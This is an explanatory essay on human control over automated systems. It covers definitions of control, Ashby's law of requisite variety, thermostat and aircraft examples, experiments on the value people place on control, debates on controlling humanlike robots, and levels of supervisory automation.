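# Human control over automated systems: from everyday tools to advanced AI

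## What control is and what it requires

Human control over automated systems is the ability of people to make machines and programs serve human goals. An automated system carries out a task with little or no human action at each step. Examples include thermostats, washing machines, spam filters, driverless taxis and AI agents that write and test software overnight. Engineers have a mature theory of how to keep a boiler at the right pressure or an aircraft on course. The subject now also includes AI systems that plan, write code and act on the internet. Researchers, companies and governments are discussing whether people could lose control of AI, and some think the loss could be permanent.

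Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) found in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even writers who discuss loss of control at length rarely say what control is. Most existing definitions are specific to one field. In the military, control means a commander's authority over subordinates. In management, it means making sure that staff carry out a strategy, and in engineering, it means manipulating an input to make an output behave as desired. Each definition works well enough in its own field, but a teacher can be in control of a class, or a party in control of a parliament, without anything an engineer would recognise as an input.

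### A definition and three tests

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals that one can plausibly attain and that would not come about anyway, and then to achieve them reliably. They shorten this to the ability to "set and get goals". A goal is a desired state of the world or a set of such states, so "between 18 and 22 °C in the office" counts as one goal.

Under this definition, a person can be in control without controlling any particular object. Control over a thing, such as a car, an employee or an AI system, is the ability to make that thing serve one's goals, and this control matters only as far as the goals depend on that thing. In the paper's example, a farmer who cannot cook stays hungry after a great harvest.

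Nobody controls the sunrise. Anyone who wants the sun to rise tomorrow will get their wish, but it would rise whatever they did. Nobody controls whether they win the lottery either, because although they can buy a ticket and might win, they cannot reliably bring about a win without cheating. What people can control also depends on the means they have at the time. For most of history, no one could plausibly have reached the moon. By the middle of the twentieth century this had become an attainable goal, and the United States then achieved it through the Apollo programme, which needed up to 400,000 workers at its height.

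Apollo also shows two distinct roles. The entity, as Chin and colleagues call it, sets the goal and may be a person, a company, a state or, at a stretch, humanity. The system is whatever the entity uses to reach the goal. The two can overlap, as they did when the American government set the goal of landing on the moon and was also part of the system used to reach it. With a thermostat they are completely separate, since a person chooses the temperature and the device maintains it.

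The definition is loose in places because what counts as "plausible" or "reliable" depends on context. A computer engineer may ask for equipment that runs 95% of the time, while a traveller asks only to arrive barring extraordinary events. The definition also has the awkward implication that people can gain control by wanting less. Someone who gives up all but a few modest ambitions, and achieves those, counts as fully in control. Chin and colleagues distinguish being in control in general from being in control of a particular goal, and the narrower notion is more useful here. A claim that people control an AI system is not very informative unless it specifies the people, the goal and the rate of failure they could accept.

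### Four conditions

According to Chin and colleagues, an entity needs four things to be in control: goals it can set and reset, a working control loop, requisite variety, and parts whose goals align with its own.

Resetting goals matters because plausible goals often fail. A traveller stuck in traffic on the way to the airport can change the route, then the flight, and can abandon the holiday if a storm is closing in on the destination. Each change gives up a lower goal to save a higher one. A traveller who cannot give up the planned route misses the flight and loses the holiday. Similarly, a parliament that cannot assemble a majority for any bill on a subject has lost control of that subject, even if every ministry is running smoothly.

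The control loop is the repeated cycle of sensing a situation, deciding what to do and intervening. The idea comes from cybernetics, the study of communication and control in machines and living things, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s. Deciding is the easiest step to overlook. Doing it well requires some model of how the world will respond, a requirement that the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby formulated as a theorem. A thermostat's model is the single rule that heat makes the room warmer. If its wiring is reversed so that the heater comes on when the room is too warm, it will drive the temperature away from the target even though all its parts work. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the decision step failed in an Uber test vehicle. Its driving system detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before impact but did not correctly classify her as a pedestrian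 or predict her path, and the car killed her.

Requisite variety means having enough different responses, with enough strength, to counter the disturbances that occur. Ashby formulated the law behind it, and *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the reasoning. If a regulator reacts in the same way to two different disturbances, two different results follow. A regulator that is to cancel every disturbance therefore needs at least as many counteractions as there are disturbances. In symbols:

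V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Here V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) the variety of the regulator's responses, K the variety that passive buffering absorbs, and V(E) the variety left over in the outcome. The subtraction works because the scale is logarithmic. Eight equally distinct disturbances amount to three bits and four responses to two, so without buffering at least one bit remains. That means at least two different outcomes, where perfect regulation would allow only one. *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) points out that the law restates a theorem about coding messages for a channel by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. It also describes how Ashby separated two roles, with one variable setting the desired outcome and the regulator acting to produce it. Control thus always requires regulation, as well as someone to choose the regulator's target.

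Chin and colleagues add a distinction between what a system can do and what it will do. An army may have more than enough guns but have them in the wrong place. Only the responses a system will actually use count towards satisfying the law.

The last condition, alignment, applies to systems whose parts pursue goals of their own. Two goals are aligned if acting on one helps to achieve the other. A delivery company cannot drive every van itself, so it needs its drivers to want the parcels to arrive on time, and it may secure this with a bonus. The drivers don't have to share its wish for more customers, and their unrelated personal goals don't matter to it, because alignment is necessary only where the goals interact. Rules that enforce alignment also limit how drivers can respond to problems. A driver who may not leave the prescribed route cannot get around a closed road, while a driver with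 complete discretion can, but can also use the van for other purposes. More variety in the parts' responses often means less assurance about how they will use it.

### A heated room

A heated room in winter is a numerical example of these conditions. The room loses 100 watts for every degree it is warmer than the air outdoors. It has a 2-kilowatt electric heater and a thermostat that someone has set to 20 °C.

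At 10 °C outdoors, the room needs 10 × 100 = 1,000 watts to stay at 20 °C, so the thermostat keeps the heater on half the time. At 0 °C it needs 2,000 watts, which is the heater's limit, and the heater runs continuously. At −5 °C it would need 2,500 watts, so the room cools until its heat losses equal the heater's output. This happens at 15 °C, when the room is 2,000 ÷ 100 = 20 degrees warmer than outdoors. No component is faulty, since the sensor reads 15 °C correctly, the thermostat correctly keeps the heater on, and the heater delivers its full rated output. The system lacks requisite variety because, once the heater is fully on, it has no further response to colder weather.

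The owner could install a 2.5-kilowatt heater, add insulation that cuts the loss to 80 watts per degree, or lower the target to 15 °C. Insulation corresponds to the buffering term K in Ashby's law, because it makes the disturbance smaller before the heater has to respond. A heater that someone has locked at half power can hold 20 °C only down to 10 °C outdoors, even though its rated power is unchanged. On a summer day at 27 °C, no amount of heating power will help, because the owner needs a way to cool the room.

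Even in mild weather, a faulty sensor can make the loop fail. If the sensor reads three degrees too high, the loop will hold the room at 17 °C while the display shows 20 °C. A sensor stuck at 19 °C is worse because the heater never switches off, and with 10 °C outdoors the room climbs to 30 °C. A stronger heater would only make the room hotter. The loss of Air France Flight 447 also began with a sensor fault. Ice crystals temporarily obstructed the aircraft's airspeed sensors, and the speed readings became unreliable. Chin and colleagues recount that the sequence ended in a complete loss of control.

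Delay can make a control system fail even when its sensor is accurate. Suppose that a room warms and cools slowly, covering about 63% of the gap to its final temperature in five hours. With 10 °C outdoors, the room would eventually reach 30 °C with the heater on and 10 °C with it off. A thermostat that checks every minute keeps the room close to 20 °C. One that checks every five hours finds the room slightly cool and turns on the heater, and by the next check the temperature is about 26 °C. It turns the heater off, and five hours later the room is at 16 °C. The temperature eventually cycles between roughly 15.4 and 24.6 °C. The person in the room is nearly always too hot or too cold, but a monthly average would hide the problem because it would be exactly 20 °C.

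Chin and colleagues class infrequent measurement as a lack of variety in time, though it could equally be called a failure of sensing. They accept that their four conditions overlap. The list is most useful for deciding where to look when a system fails but its parts seem to be working.

### Kinds and degrees of control

Most control is less clear-cut than holding a room at 20 °C. The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whose work Chin and colleagues discuss, says people have control in different forms and to different degrees. Control can be direct or indirect. A driver controls a car's direction directly by turning the wheel, while a passenger with a willing chauffeur controls it indirectly by saying where to go. People can control some things only indirectly. Nobody can simply decide to be in a good mood, but a person who knows that a run in the forest usually helps can go for a run.

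Control can also be robust or fragile, depending on how well it survives changes in circumstances. A skilled driver keeps control of a car in rain and when tired, while a poor one may manage only on a dry road in daylight. The two look the same on a fine day, so smooth operation in easy conditions is weak evidence of robust control. Likewise, days when the temperature stayed above freezing gave little evidence of whether control of the heater was robust.

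Nyholm then lists dimensions along which a person can have more or less control over a thing:

- whether its behaviour matches the person's wishes, values or instructions;
- how well the person understands it;
- whether the person can monitor it;
- how precisely, easily and often the person can intervene;
- whether the person can change it or stop it.

These match the four conditions fairly well. Monitoring and intervention are two steps of the control loop, and understanding provides the model for the step between them. Fitting a person's wishes is alignment, and being able to change or stop a system lets people act on a new goal. Requisite variety is not listed separately but is included under robustness.

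Different people can hold different dimensions of control over the same system. In a driverless taxi, the passenger chooses the destination and perhaps has a button that makes the car pull over. Engineers understand the software, as far as anyone does, and a remote operator watches the fleet. The company can withdraw the cars from service, and the city can revoke its permit. Each has some control, but it is possible that none has enough to prevent a given accident. A higher score on every dimension is not always better, because the value of control depends on what or whom one controls.

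### Influence, power, prediction and alignment

Control is easily confused with influence and power. Influence means making a difference to what happens. A motorist who brakes for no reason and causes a three-kilometre jam greatly influences the traffic but does not control it, because the jam serves no goal of his. Power, the capacity to produce large effects, is closer to control, since requisite variety includes strength. But a 10-kilowatt heater with no thermostat will overheat the room, even though it has five times the power of the one in the example. A helmsman can bring a boat into harbour with far less strength than the wind.

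Prediction and control do not require each other. Astronomers can forecast eclipses to the second but cannot change them. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C without a weather forecast, because feedback corrects errors after they appear. Feedback works only if errors show up in time and someone can still correct them.

Confusing control with alignment has the most serious consequences for AI. An automated system is aligned when it pursues what people want it to pursue. A chauffeur who always drives to the right place but would ignore a request to stop is aligned with the passenger as long as their wishes agree. The passenger has no control over him, and will discover this when they disagree. Control can also exist without alignment, as when a prison holds inmates who would leave at the first opportunity, for as long as the walls and guards hold. The blog essay *The Varieties Of The Technological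 Control Problem* recalls Wiener's use of Goethe's poem about the sorcerer's apprentice, in which a broom fetches water as ordered and floods the house. The apprentice's instruction did not match what he wanted, and he had no way to stop the broom. Either a better instruction or the ability to stop it would have spared him most of the flood.

### The objection from social systems theory

Some social theorists doubt that anyone can control anything as complex as an economy or a public debate. They draw mainly on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who described modern society as a collection of self-contained systems such as law, science, politics and the economy. Each system works with its own distinction, such as legal or illegal in law and paying or not paying in the economy. On this view, a government regulation reaches the economy only as an "irritation", which firms translate into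 costs and prices, and society has no centre from which anyone could direct the whole. *Irritation Design* (Mölders, 2021) quotes Luhmann's example of environmental damage, to which politicians respond with rhetoric, firms with higher prices, and scientists with research that reveals still more ignorance.

Steven Watson and Erik Brezovec, whose 2025 paper Chin and colleagues discuss, argue that an outsider can "perturb" a social system but never instruct or command it, and should aim for "attunement" to the way it already works. Donella Meadows, a systems analyst, had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expecting to learn how to predict and control systems, but she reached a similar view. She wrote in *Dancing With Systems* that self-organising systems with nonlinear feedback are inherently unpredictable and "are not controllable".

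The thermostat illustrates why Meadows's second claim does not follow from her first. Watson and Brezovec's alternative to control looks very much like control. They recommend observing how a system operates, shaping its conditions and perturbing it in ways it can respond to by its own logic. A person who does this and usually gets the intended result meets the definition of control. Heating a room to 20 °C works the same way, since the heater perturbs the air and the physics of the room determines how the temperature responds. Drivers also control their cars by perturbing them towards a goal.

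With the terminology settled, the remaining question is how often such perturbations succeed in practice. Mayntz and Scharpf, two German social scientists who had argued with Luhmann for years, answered from their own field research in the lecture *Politische Steuerung* (2005). Some of the government programmes they had studied achieved their aims, while others went off course or collapsed. During the stagflation of the 1970s, some countries kept full employment and fairly stable prices, while others suffered mass unemployment and rising inflation. Where a sector did resist, as German health care did, Mayntz traced the resistance mostly to organised groups able to fight a reform, and much less to any closed logic of the system. Mölders, working within Luhmann's theory, reaches the compatible conclusion that people can design irritations that others find hard to ignore, and that some designs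 are more likely to have an effect than others.

This evidence suggests that governments have modest control over their economies. Mayntz and Scharpf compare national economic policy to a regatta in which unequally equipped boats try to hold an approximate course with unreliable compasses in changing weather. No one can guarantee when a boat will arrive, and some may be wrecked, but the crews still have some influence over where they go. Mayntz and Scharpf also warn that the successes do not show that governments can steer their economies in general, because the remedies that worked differed too much between countries and depended on conditions abroad. They count Germany, for instance, as a success in the 1970s and 1980s but not in the 1990s. In Nyholm's terms, the control was real but mostly indirect and not very robust.

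## Why people want control, and when they should want less

People want control over machines for five main reasons: safety, getting the result they want, accountability for what happens, personal autonomy, and the feeling of agency, which is the experience of making something happen oneself. The first three make control useful as a means, while the last two may make it valuable in itself. Someone who wants control only as a means should give it up as soon as another arrangement serves the end better, but someone who values it for itself can reasonably accept somewhat less safety or worse results to keep it.

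### Control as a means

In discussions of AI, the main reason given for human control is safety. In 1960 Norbert Wiener argued that people who cannot interfere with a running machine need to be certain beforehand that they gave it the right purpose. On this argument, the ability to interfere protects people against a badly chosen goal. It is most valuable when they are unsure of the goal and a mistake would do great damage. It does more harm than good if people's interventions cause more accidents than they prevent, so safety is a reason to give control to those who can tell when to intervene.

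Wanting a particular result is a good reason to control the goal, but often a poor reason to control the steps. A driver using a navigation program should choose the destination, because only she knows where she wants to go. But suppose the program picks the faster of two routes 80% of the time, and she picks it 60% of the time. If she overrules the program whenever they disagree, she always takes her own route and gets the faster one only 60% of the time. If she cares only about arriving early, she should mostly follow the program's route, and overrule it when she has information it lacks, such as that a street party has closed a road.

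Anyone who must answer for an outcome has reason to want some control over it, because it is unfair to blame people for what they could not affect. This control can be indirect. The law often makes an employer pay for harm that an employee causes at work, even though the employer does not direct everything the employee does. The employer needs the power to choose, instruct and dismiss staff, and similar powers may be enough for a person who answers for automated decisions.

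### Autonomy, dignity and control over one's environment

People who value control only as a means would have no complaint about a guardian who ran their lives, as long as every result was at least as good as they would have achieved alone. But most people would feel they had lost something, and Nyholm has collected several philosophical accounts of what that might be.

The Stoics counted self-control as part of virtue, so on their view anyone who pursues virtue as an end in itself has a reason to value self-control as an end too. Immanuel Kant counted self-control as part of a person's inner worth, but thought it good without qualification only when combined with a good will, since a cool-headed villain is more dangerous than one who loses his temper. Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, treats self-control as an aspect of human dignity. Martha Nussbaum lists "control over one's environment"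 among ten capabilities that belong to a good and dignified life, and regards these capabilities as ends. Nyholm adds that people admire a gymnast's control over her body or a violinist's control over the instrument regardless of any further use of the skill.

Waldron's premises, that dignity matters in itself and that self-control is part of dignity, do not imply that self-control would matter on its own. A note can be essential to a beautiful melody without being beautiful. The safer conclusion, which Nyholm's wording allows, is that self-control has value as part of something people value for itself. This is enough to explain what is wrong with the perfect guardian, who takes away part of a dignified life and can offer only good results in exchange.

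Autonomy gives people a strong claim to control the decisions that shape their own lives, but hardly any claim to control the machinery that carries those decisions out. Nussbaum's phrase refers to taking part in politics, being able to work and holding property. A tenant loses no control of this kind when a thermostat runs the heater at the temperature she has chosen. She might lose some if the landlord chose the temperature for every flat, and she would lose much more if a program decided whether she could work and she had no way to contest the decision.

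### What people pay to keep control

Philosophers can argue that control is valuable in itself, but it takes experiments to find out whether ordinary people value it that way. Such experiments are hard to design because wanting control and overestimating one's own ability lead to the same choices. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters Controlling for Control* gives an example that goes back to the psychologists Chip Heath and Amos Tversky. A woman who thinks she has a 60% chance of finishing in the top half on some task may still prefer betting on herself to taking a bet with a known 70% chance of the same payoff. An observer who sees only her choice will conclude that she overrates herself, even though she judges her chances realistically and simply likes to depend on her own performance.

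Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, separated the two by measuring beliefs apart from choices. In the procedure, described in a working-paper version (Owens, Grossman and Fackler 2012), each participant looked at twenty logic questions for 15 seconds each, ten that she would later have to answer and ten that an anonymous partner would. She estimated the chance that each would be answered correctly, under a payment rule that rewarded honest estimates. She learned only afterwards that she would also choose one bet from each of several pairs. One bet in each pair paid $20 if she answered a certain question correctly, and the other paid $20 if her partner answered a different one correctly. The screen showed her earlier estimates. If she had put her chance at 45% and her partner's at 50%, betting on herself would cost her 5% of $20, or one dollar on average.

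Participants bet on themselves in 64.9% of the decisions. If they had cared only about money, their stated beliefs would have led them to do so in 56.4%. If those beliefs had also been accurate, the figure would have been about 50%, because chance decided who took which quiz. Overconfidence therefore accounts for roughly 6 percentage points of the excess over 50%, and the other 8.5 points come from choices that participants expected to cost them money or at best make no difference. On average, they were willing to give up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings from the bets.

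In the earlier version, almost everyone took the better bet when the two estimates were more than 20 points apart. The extra bets on oneself came mostly when the estimates were close, so participants seem to have been willing to give up only a little for control. But under the stricter of two ways of estimating each person's premium, only 18 of the 69 participants with consistent choices paid to keep control, while six paid to avoid it and 45 did neither.

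People also know more about their own abilities than about a stranger's, and may bet on themselves simply because they dislike vague odds. Owens and colleagues tested this by giving some participants much more information about the partner and the difficulty of the question. The average premium per person did not fall. In the pooled choices, however, the effect fell from 4.4 points to 0.4 for the best-informed group, which the economists attribute to a few people who repeatedly bet against themselves. That group had only 26 participants, too few to settle whether a dislike of vague odds explains the premium.

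In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) studied a setting closer to a workplace. One participant, the principal, had the right to make decisions about a project and could keep that right or delegate it to another participant, the agent. The principal stated the minimum effort she would require from the agent to delegate. At exactly that level of effort, she should find keeping the right and delegating it equally attractive. Each option amounts to a lottery, so the experimenters could later ask the principals to price both lotteries with no decision right attached.

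Suppose a principal values the lottery she would face by keeping control at $10, but will delegate only if the lottery she would then face is worth at least $12 to her. These values already account for the money and the risk, so the extra $2 must be what the right to decide is worth to her. The large majority of participants valued decision rights in this way, beyond any benefit the rights brought them.

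People's motive for wanting control is less certain. *On the economic value of decision rights*, a 2023 Hamburg doctoral thesis, found that people who valued deciding more also preferred self-determination more strongly. When they stood to lose money, they also tended to prefer that others not interfere. An aversion to paternalism played no significant part. This fits the philosophical arguments fairly well, since it suggests that people value running their own affairs more than they resent paternalistic help. These are correlations, though, and the sums at stake in such experiments are small.

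In both experiments the participants had real control, because their answers or decisions affected what they earned. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey investigated how much control people need before they will accept a machine's judgement. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* summarises their finding that people refuse to use algorithms that predict far better than they do, unless they can have some small effect on the prediction. In their 2018 paper, participants forecast how students would do on a standardised test. The participants' willingness to use the algorithm depended little on how much they were allowed to change its forecasts.

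*Don't patronize me!* suggests that people want authorship, meaning a hand in the outcome. If they wanted control in order to correct the algorithm's errors, the size of the permitted change should matter a great deal, because a user who can shift a forecast by five points can do little about one that is 30 points out. A small adjustment satisfies the wish for authorship and leaves most of the algorithm's accuracy intact, which is useful to a forecaster. But a company could also use small adjustments to get customers to accept a system they can barely influence, and a setting that does nothing might work just as well. People's willingness to use a system is therefore poor evidence that they control it.

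### Feeling in control without being in control

Psychologists call the feeling of controlling one's own actions and their effects the sense of agency. They measure it with questionnaires and with indirect signs that are less open to bias. The feeling depends heavily on whether what happens matches what people intended, so it doesn't always match how much control they have. *Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control* (Tiebosch, 2024) reviews experiments in which people steered something with or without a computer's help. People could feel less agency when they had full manual control but poor results than when the computer did part of the steering and the results improved. Other studies have found that automation weakens the feeling.

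Tiebosch takes the experiments with helpful computers as evidence that a machine can be under human control if it acts on a person's deeper intentions, even when it overrides a particular movement. The experiments better support the weaker claim that a match between wishes and results makes people feel in control, whether or not they could have changed anything.

Feeling in control can help even when the control isn't real. *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes an experiment in which patients with panic disorder breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can bring on severe anxiety. The experimenters gave some of them a dial and said it could reduce the gas. The dial did nothing, but these patients reported less anxiety and had fewer symptoms of panic. Such a belief is harmless and helpful for someone who has to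 sit through an unpleasant half hour, but it could be fatal in a room with a real gas leak.

The best-known research on such mistaken beliefs comes from the American psychologist Ellen Langer. In *The Illusion of Control*, Langer (1975) defined the illusion as expecting a probability of personal success "inappropriately higher than the objective probability would warrant". She proposed that games of chance produce it when they have features of games of skill, such as choice, competition, familiarity and active involvement.

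In Langer's most famous study, 53 office workers paid a dollar each for lottery tickets, which were cards with pictures of football players. Twenty-seven workers picked their own card, and her team gave each of the other 26 a card that matched one of those choices. Shortly before the draw, the experimenter asked each worker what price they would accept for the ticket. Those who had chosen their card asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96. With a single prize of $53, each ticket was worth a dollar. Asking for $8.67 would make sense only for someone who thought the chance of winning was about one in six, rather than one in 53.

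In another of Langer's studies, people more clearly hurt their own chances of winning. Some participants learned their three lottery numbers over several days, and others learned all three at once. Langer then offered to swap everyone's ticket for one in a lottery with plainly better odds. Clark and Wohl report that 64% of those who had learned their numbers over several days kept the old ticket, compared with 32% of the others.

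Neither result proves that people misjudged the odds. A worker may have liked the footballer on the card, or imagined how painful it would be to sell the winning ticket. The blog post *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015) drew attention to four experiments by Anton Kühberger and colleagues, published twenty years earlier, that had failed to reproduce the effect. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), who had firmly expected the effect to be real, then ran 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 participants. In one experiment, people either chose a number from one to six or received one at random, and could bet up to 50 cents on it. Both groups bet 21 cents on average. In another, people who chose three numbers rated their chance of winning at 5.49 on a nine-point scale, and those who received theirs rated it at 5.45.

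In later experiments with a prize hidden in one of several boxes, some people who chose a box did rate it above the rest, but they had already thought it more likely to hold the prize. People who favour the middle box will pick it when they can, whereas a random draw will usually give them another one. The choosers therefore look more confident as a group, even though choosing has changed nobody's mind. Klusowski and colleagues also found that having a choice made people feel more likely to succeed when it really did improve their chances. At least in these simple tasks, people could tell real control from a meaningless choice.

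*Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition* (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024) repeated the last of these experiments with 3,064 people and three boxes, after telling everyone that the boxes had equal chances. Of those who chose a box, 22.0% gave unequal odds, compared with 22.2% of those who received a box at random and 20.7% of those who gave their odds beforehand. Belief in things like fate and horoscopes and the severity of gambling problems each predicted unequal odds much better than choice did.

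One part of Langer's work has held up better. She and Jane Roth found that people who win early in a series of coin tosses come to think they are good at predicting coins. FORRT's *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a successful online replication from 2022, with a smaller effect than expected. Clark and Wohl also defend the wider idea, because gamblers do believe in special numbers and in their own skill, even if choosing doesn't cause those beliefs. For users of automated systems, early success is probably the more relevant danger. An owner whose system works well for the first few weeks may think her control over it is more robust than it is, though applying the coin-toss finding to machines is only a plausible guess.

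### When a machine should not simply obey

Too much control can also harm the people who have it. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that anyone could control a highly advanced AI, gives the example of a self-driving car that immediately obeys every spoken order. If a passenger tells it to stop on a motorway, it brakes hard in its lane and causes a major crash. Yampolskiy concludes that in some circumstances people cannot have both full control and complete safety.

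At 120 km/h a car covers about 33 metres every second. Suppose another car follows one second behind, and its driver needs a second and a half to react when the first car brakes. She travels 50 metres before she touches the brake, but the gap was only 33 metres. If both cars brake equally hard, she will hit the car in front.

The example is a strong objection to literal obedience, but a weaker one to control in the sense of setting goals and reliably achieving them. The passenger presumably wanted to get out of the car alive. A car that slows down, signals and pulls in at the next safe place serves that goal better than one that stops immediately. Giving up some control over the brakes gives her more control over the outcome she cares about.

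This answer does not cover two cases. In one, the passenger knows of a danger that the car has not detected, such as smoke coming from under her seat. If the car drives on for three kilometres to a convenient exit, it overrides her decision at the worst moment. In the other, she wants to stop in the fast lane whatever happens to anyone else. The claim of the people in the cars behind outweighs hers, and limiting her control protects them. A sensible design would let her insist on stopping but let the car choose a place and a rate of braking that do not endanger others. How long the car may take to stop should depend on how urgent she says the matter is.

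Control also takes time and attention. People use machines so that they don't have to attend to every step, and someone who checks each step gets little from the machine. Owens and colleagues give the example of an executive who micromanages subordinates with more specialised skills than hers. If she values control for itself, some loss may be worth it to her, but her shareholders have no reason to accept that loss because they don't enjoy the control.

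### Controlling persons and machines that resemble them

The most serious objection to control applies to control over a person. Slavery is the extreme case, and it is wrong even when the slave is treated well. Control is an ability, so someone can have it over another person without ever using it. The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could do so at any time.

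Nyholm builds on this to raise what he calls a new control problem. The old problem is that people may lose control over AI. The new one is to say when complete control over a robot or an AI system is ethically good without reservation, and when something is wrong with wanting it. His argument about humanlike machines runs roughly as follows:

1. It is bad in itself for one person to try to control another completely.
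2. A machine that looks and behaves like a human being is either a person or a representation of one.
3. Treating a representation of a person in a degrading way can be objectionable because of what it expresses, even if the machine feels nothing.
4. Complete control over a humanlike machine is therefore objectionable, or at least in poor taste.
5. A lack of control over such a machine may be dangerous.

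Anyone who builds such a machine therefore faces a dilemma. Nyholm advises against building humanlike robots unless there is a strong reason for the human form. He accepts that there may be one for Kaspar, a robot that therapists have tried with autistic children. He sees no such reason for the Tesla Bot, a faceless, human-shaped robot that Elon Musk presented in 2021 as a machine people could overpower or outrun. Nyholm would be more troubled by complete control over a robot like Erica, which the Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro built to look like a real woman, and most troubled by complete control over a copy of a particular living person.

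Nyholm doubts that robots will become persons, so his argument depends mainly on the third premise. He supports it by comparing control with violence. Someone who beats a lifelike robot does not hurt it, but the act may glorify violence against people. Whether controlling a robot similarly glorifies control over people depends a good deal on context. Puppeteers have complete control over figures in human form, and hardly anyone objects. An owner who enjoys ordering a lifelike servant about is more disturbing. The difference seems to be the owner's pleasure in domination, since the amount of control may be the same in both cases.

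The philosopher Daniela Vacek replied to Nyholm in 2023 with two objections. She argues, for one, that complete control is the wrong notion because nobody wants it. Even a jealous husband who dictates what his wife wears and whom she meets does not want to decide how often she blinks. Complete control over an AI system would also remove most of the benefit of having one. Vacek instead proposes "considerable control", meaning control that is extensive and robust enough for the context. She acknowledges that this improves Nyholm's argument without refuting it, because the jealous husband's considerable control is bad enough.

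Her other, more fundamental objection is that considerable control over another person is often acceptable and sometimes a duty. Parents, teachers, employers and heads of research projects must exercise it to do their jobs well, within limits set by their roles. An employer may check that work is correct but may not interfere with an employee's religion, and a teacher may stop a pupil from smoking in class but may not choose the pupil's friends. If control over real people can be acceptable, then controlling a robot is not wrong merely because it represents controlling a person. Vacek would judge control over an emotional-support robot by the robot's purpose. Its owner may make sure that it is safe and does its job, but probably should not make it insult people.

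Vacek's examples show that the first premise needs a limit, but Nyholm still has a good answer. Most of the relationships Vacek lists come with protections. An employee can resign, a pupil goes home at the end of the school day, and outsiders can step in when a parent abuses a child. A robot's owner can command it at any hour, sell it, change its character or erase it. That looks much more like owning a person than employing one, and Nyholm thinks people should not imitate such ownership. Vacek's reply would work for robots whose owners had only limited powers over them, but few manufacturers would have a reason to sell such robots.

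The computer scientist Joanna Bryson considers the whole debate a mistake, because she sees machines as tools. In a 2010 essay with the deliberately provocative title "Robots should be slaves", she argued that people own robots, design their goals and remain responsible for them, so controlling a robot wrongs nobody. If she is right about what robots are, they are not persons. The claim about representation could still hold, since people can use an object such as a flag or an effigy to express contempt. Bryson and Nyholm reach similar practical conclusions, as both would rather that engineers did not build machines that invite people to mistake them for persons.

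Removing the face might not be enough to prevent that. Vacek mentions users who fell in love with chatbots and grieved when a software update changed them, even though these programs have no body.

Nyholm also suggests, more positively, that when an AI system pursues its user's own goals, it extends the user's agency, and control over it becomes a kind of self-control. Such control could then have the value that Kant and Waldron find in self-control. A hospital that keeps its diagnostic software under control would show a virtue, and one that lets it run unchecked would resemble a man who drinks too much and loses control of his car. The comparison works for carelessness, but it is less convincing when a well-run hospital loses control of its software through a fault that no one could have found, because the staff did not lack self-discipline. For most tools, it is simpler to say that control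 is useful and that losing it can be a failure of responsibility.

The hardest case would be a machine with interests of its own, a possibility that the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza take seriously. Controlling such a machine could wrong it, and a less humanlike design would only hide the wrong. But people would not necessarily have to give up control. Health officials may confine a person who carries a dangerous infection, even though the person has done nothing wrong, but must release them once the danger has passed. Similar control over a machine with interests could be justified for as long as the machine was dangerous, but not for its owner's convenience.

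## Supervising a machine that does the work

A person who chooses only the goal and leaves the steps to a machine moves from operating the machine to overseeing it, which means that she monitors it and can correct, override or stop it. Although the machine now does most of the work, overseeing it makes different demands from operating it. A driver who steers notices a bend because she has to turn the wheel, but if her car steers itself, she has to notice the one bend that it is about to miss, perhaps after an hour in which it took every bend perfectly.

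### How much the machine does

Engineers described the steps between operating and overseeing in research on undersea robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. They distinguished ten levels at which a person and a computer can share a task. In the version that later became standard, the levels are roughly these:

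1. The person does everything without help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It carries out the suggestion unless the person objects within a set time.
7. It acts, and then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for it.
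10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

The step from level five to level six matters most for oversight. At level five, the computer needs the person's approval before it acts, but at level six it goes ahead unless she objects, even if she is asleep.

A single scale doesn't show which part of the task the machine has taken over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. This is the control loop with its middle step divided in two, and a designer can automate each part to a different level. A smoke alarm gathers and analyses information but leaves people in the building to choose an action and carry it out, while a sprinkler system does all four. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes the work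 people do as well as replacing some of it. With either scheme, a designer still has to find out how well people will do the part that remains.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers often leave people tasks they cannot do well. She wrote mainly about process industries such as chemical production, with some examples from aircraft. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate everything they can specify in advance. Operators are left with the tasks the designers could not automate, and must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. Watching requires steady attention, and taking over requires skill and an up-to-date picture of the process. Operators maintain that skill and picture by running the process themselves. Because the machine now runs it for them, they become less prepared for a failure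 as the automation improves.

Bainbridge supported each step with observations from industry and psychology. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it oscillate. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched for a long time may have become a beginner again. By the time the operator takes over, something has usually gone wrong, so she needs more skill than usual and must also know what the process has been doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand would sometimes come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but there is no time for that in an emergency.

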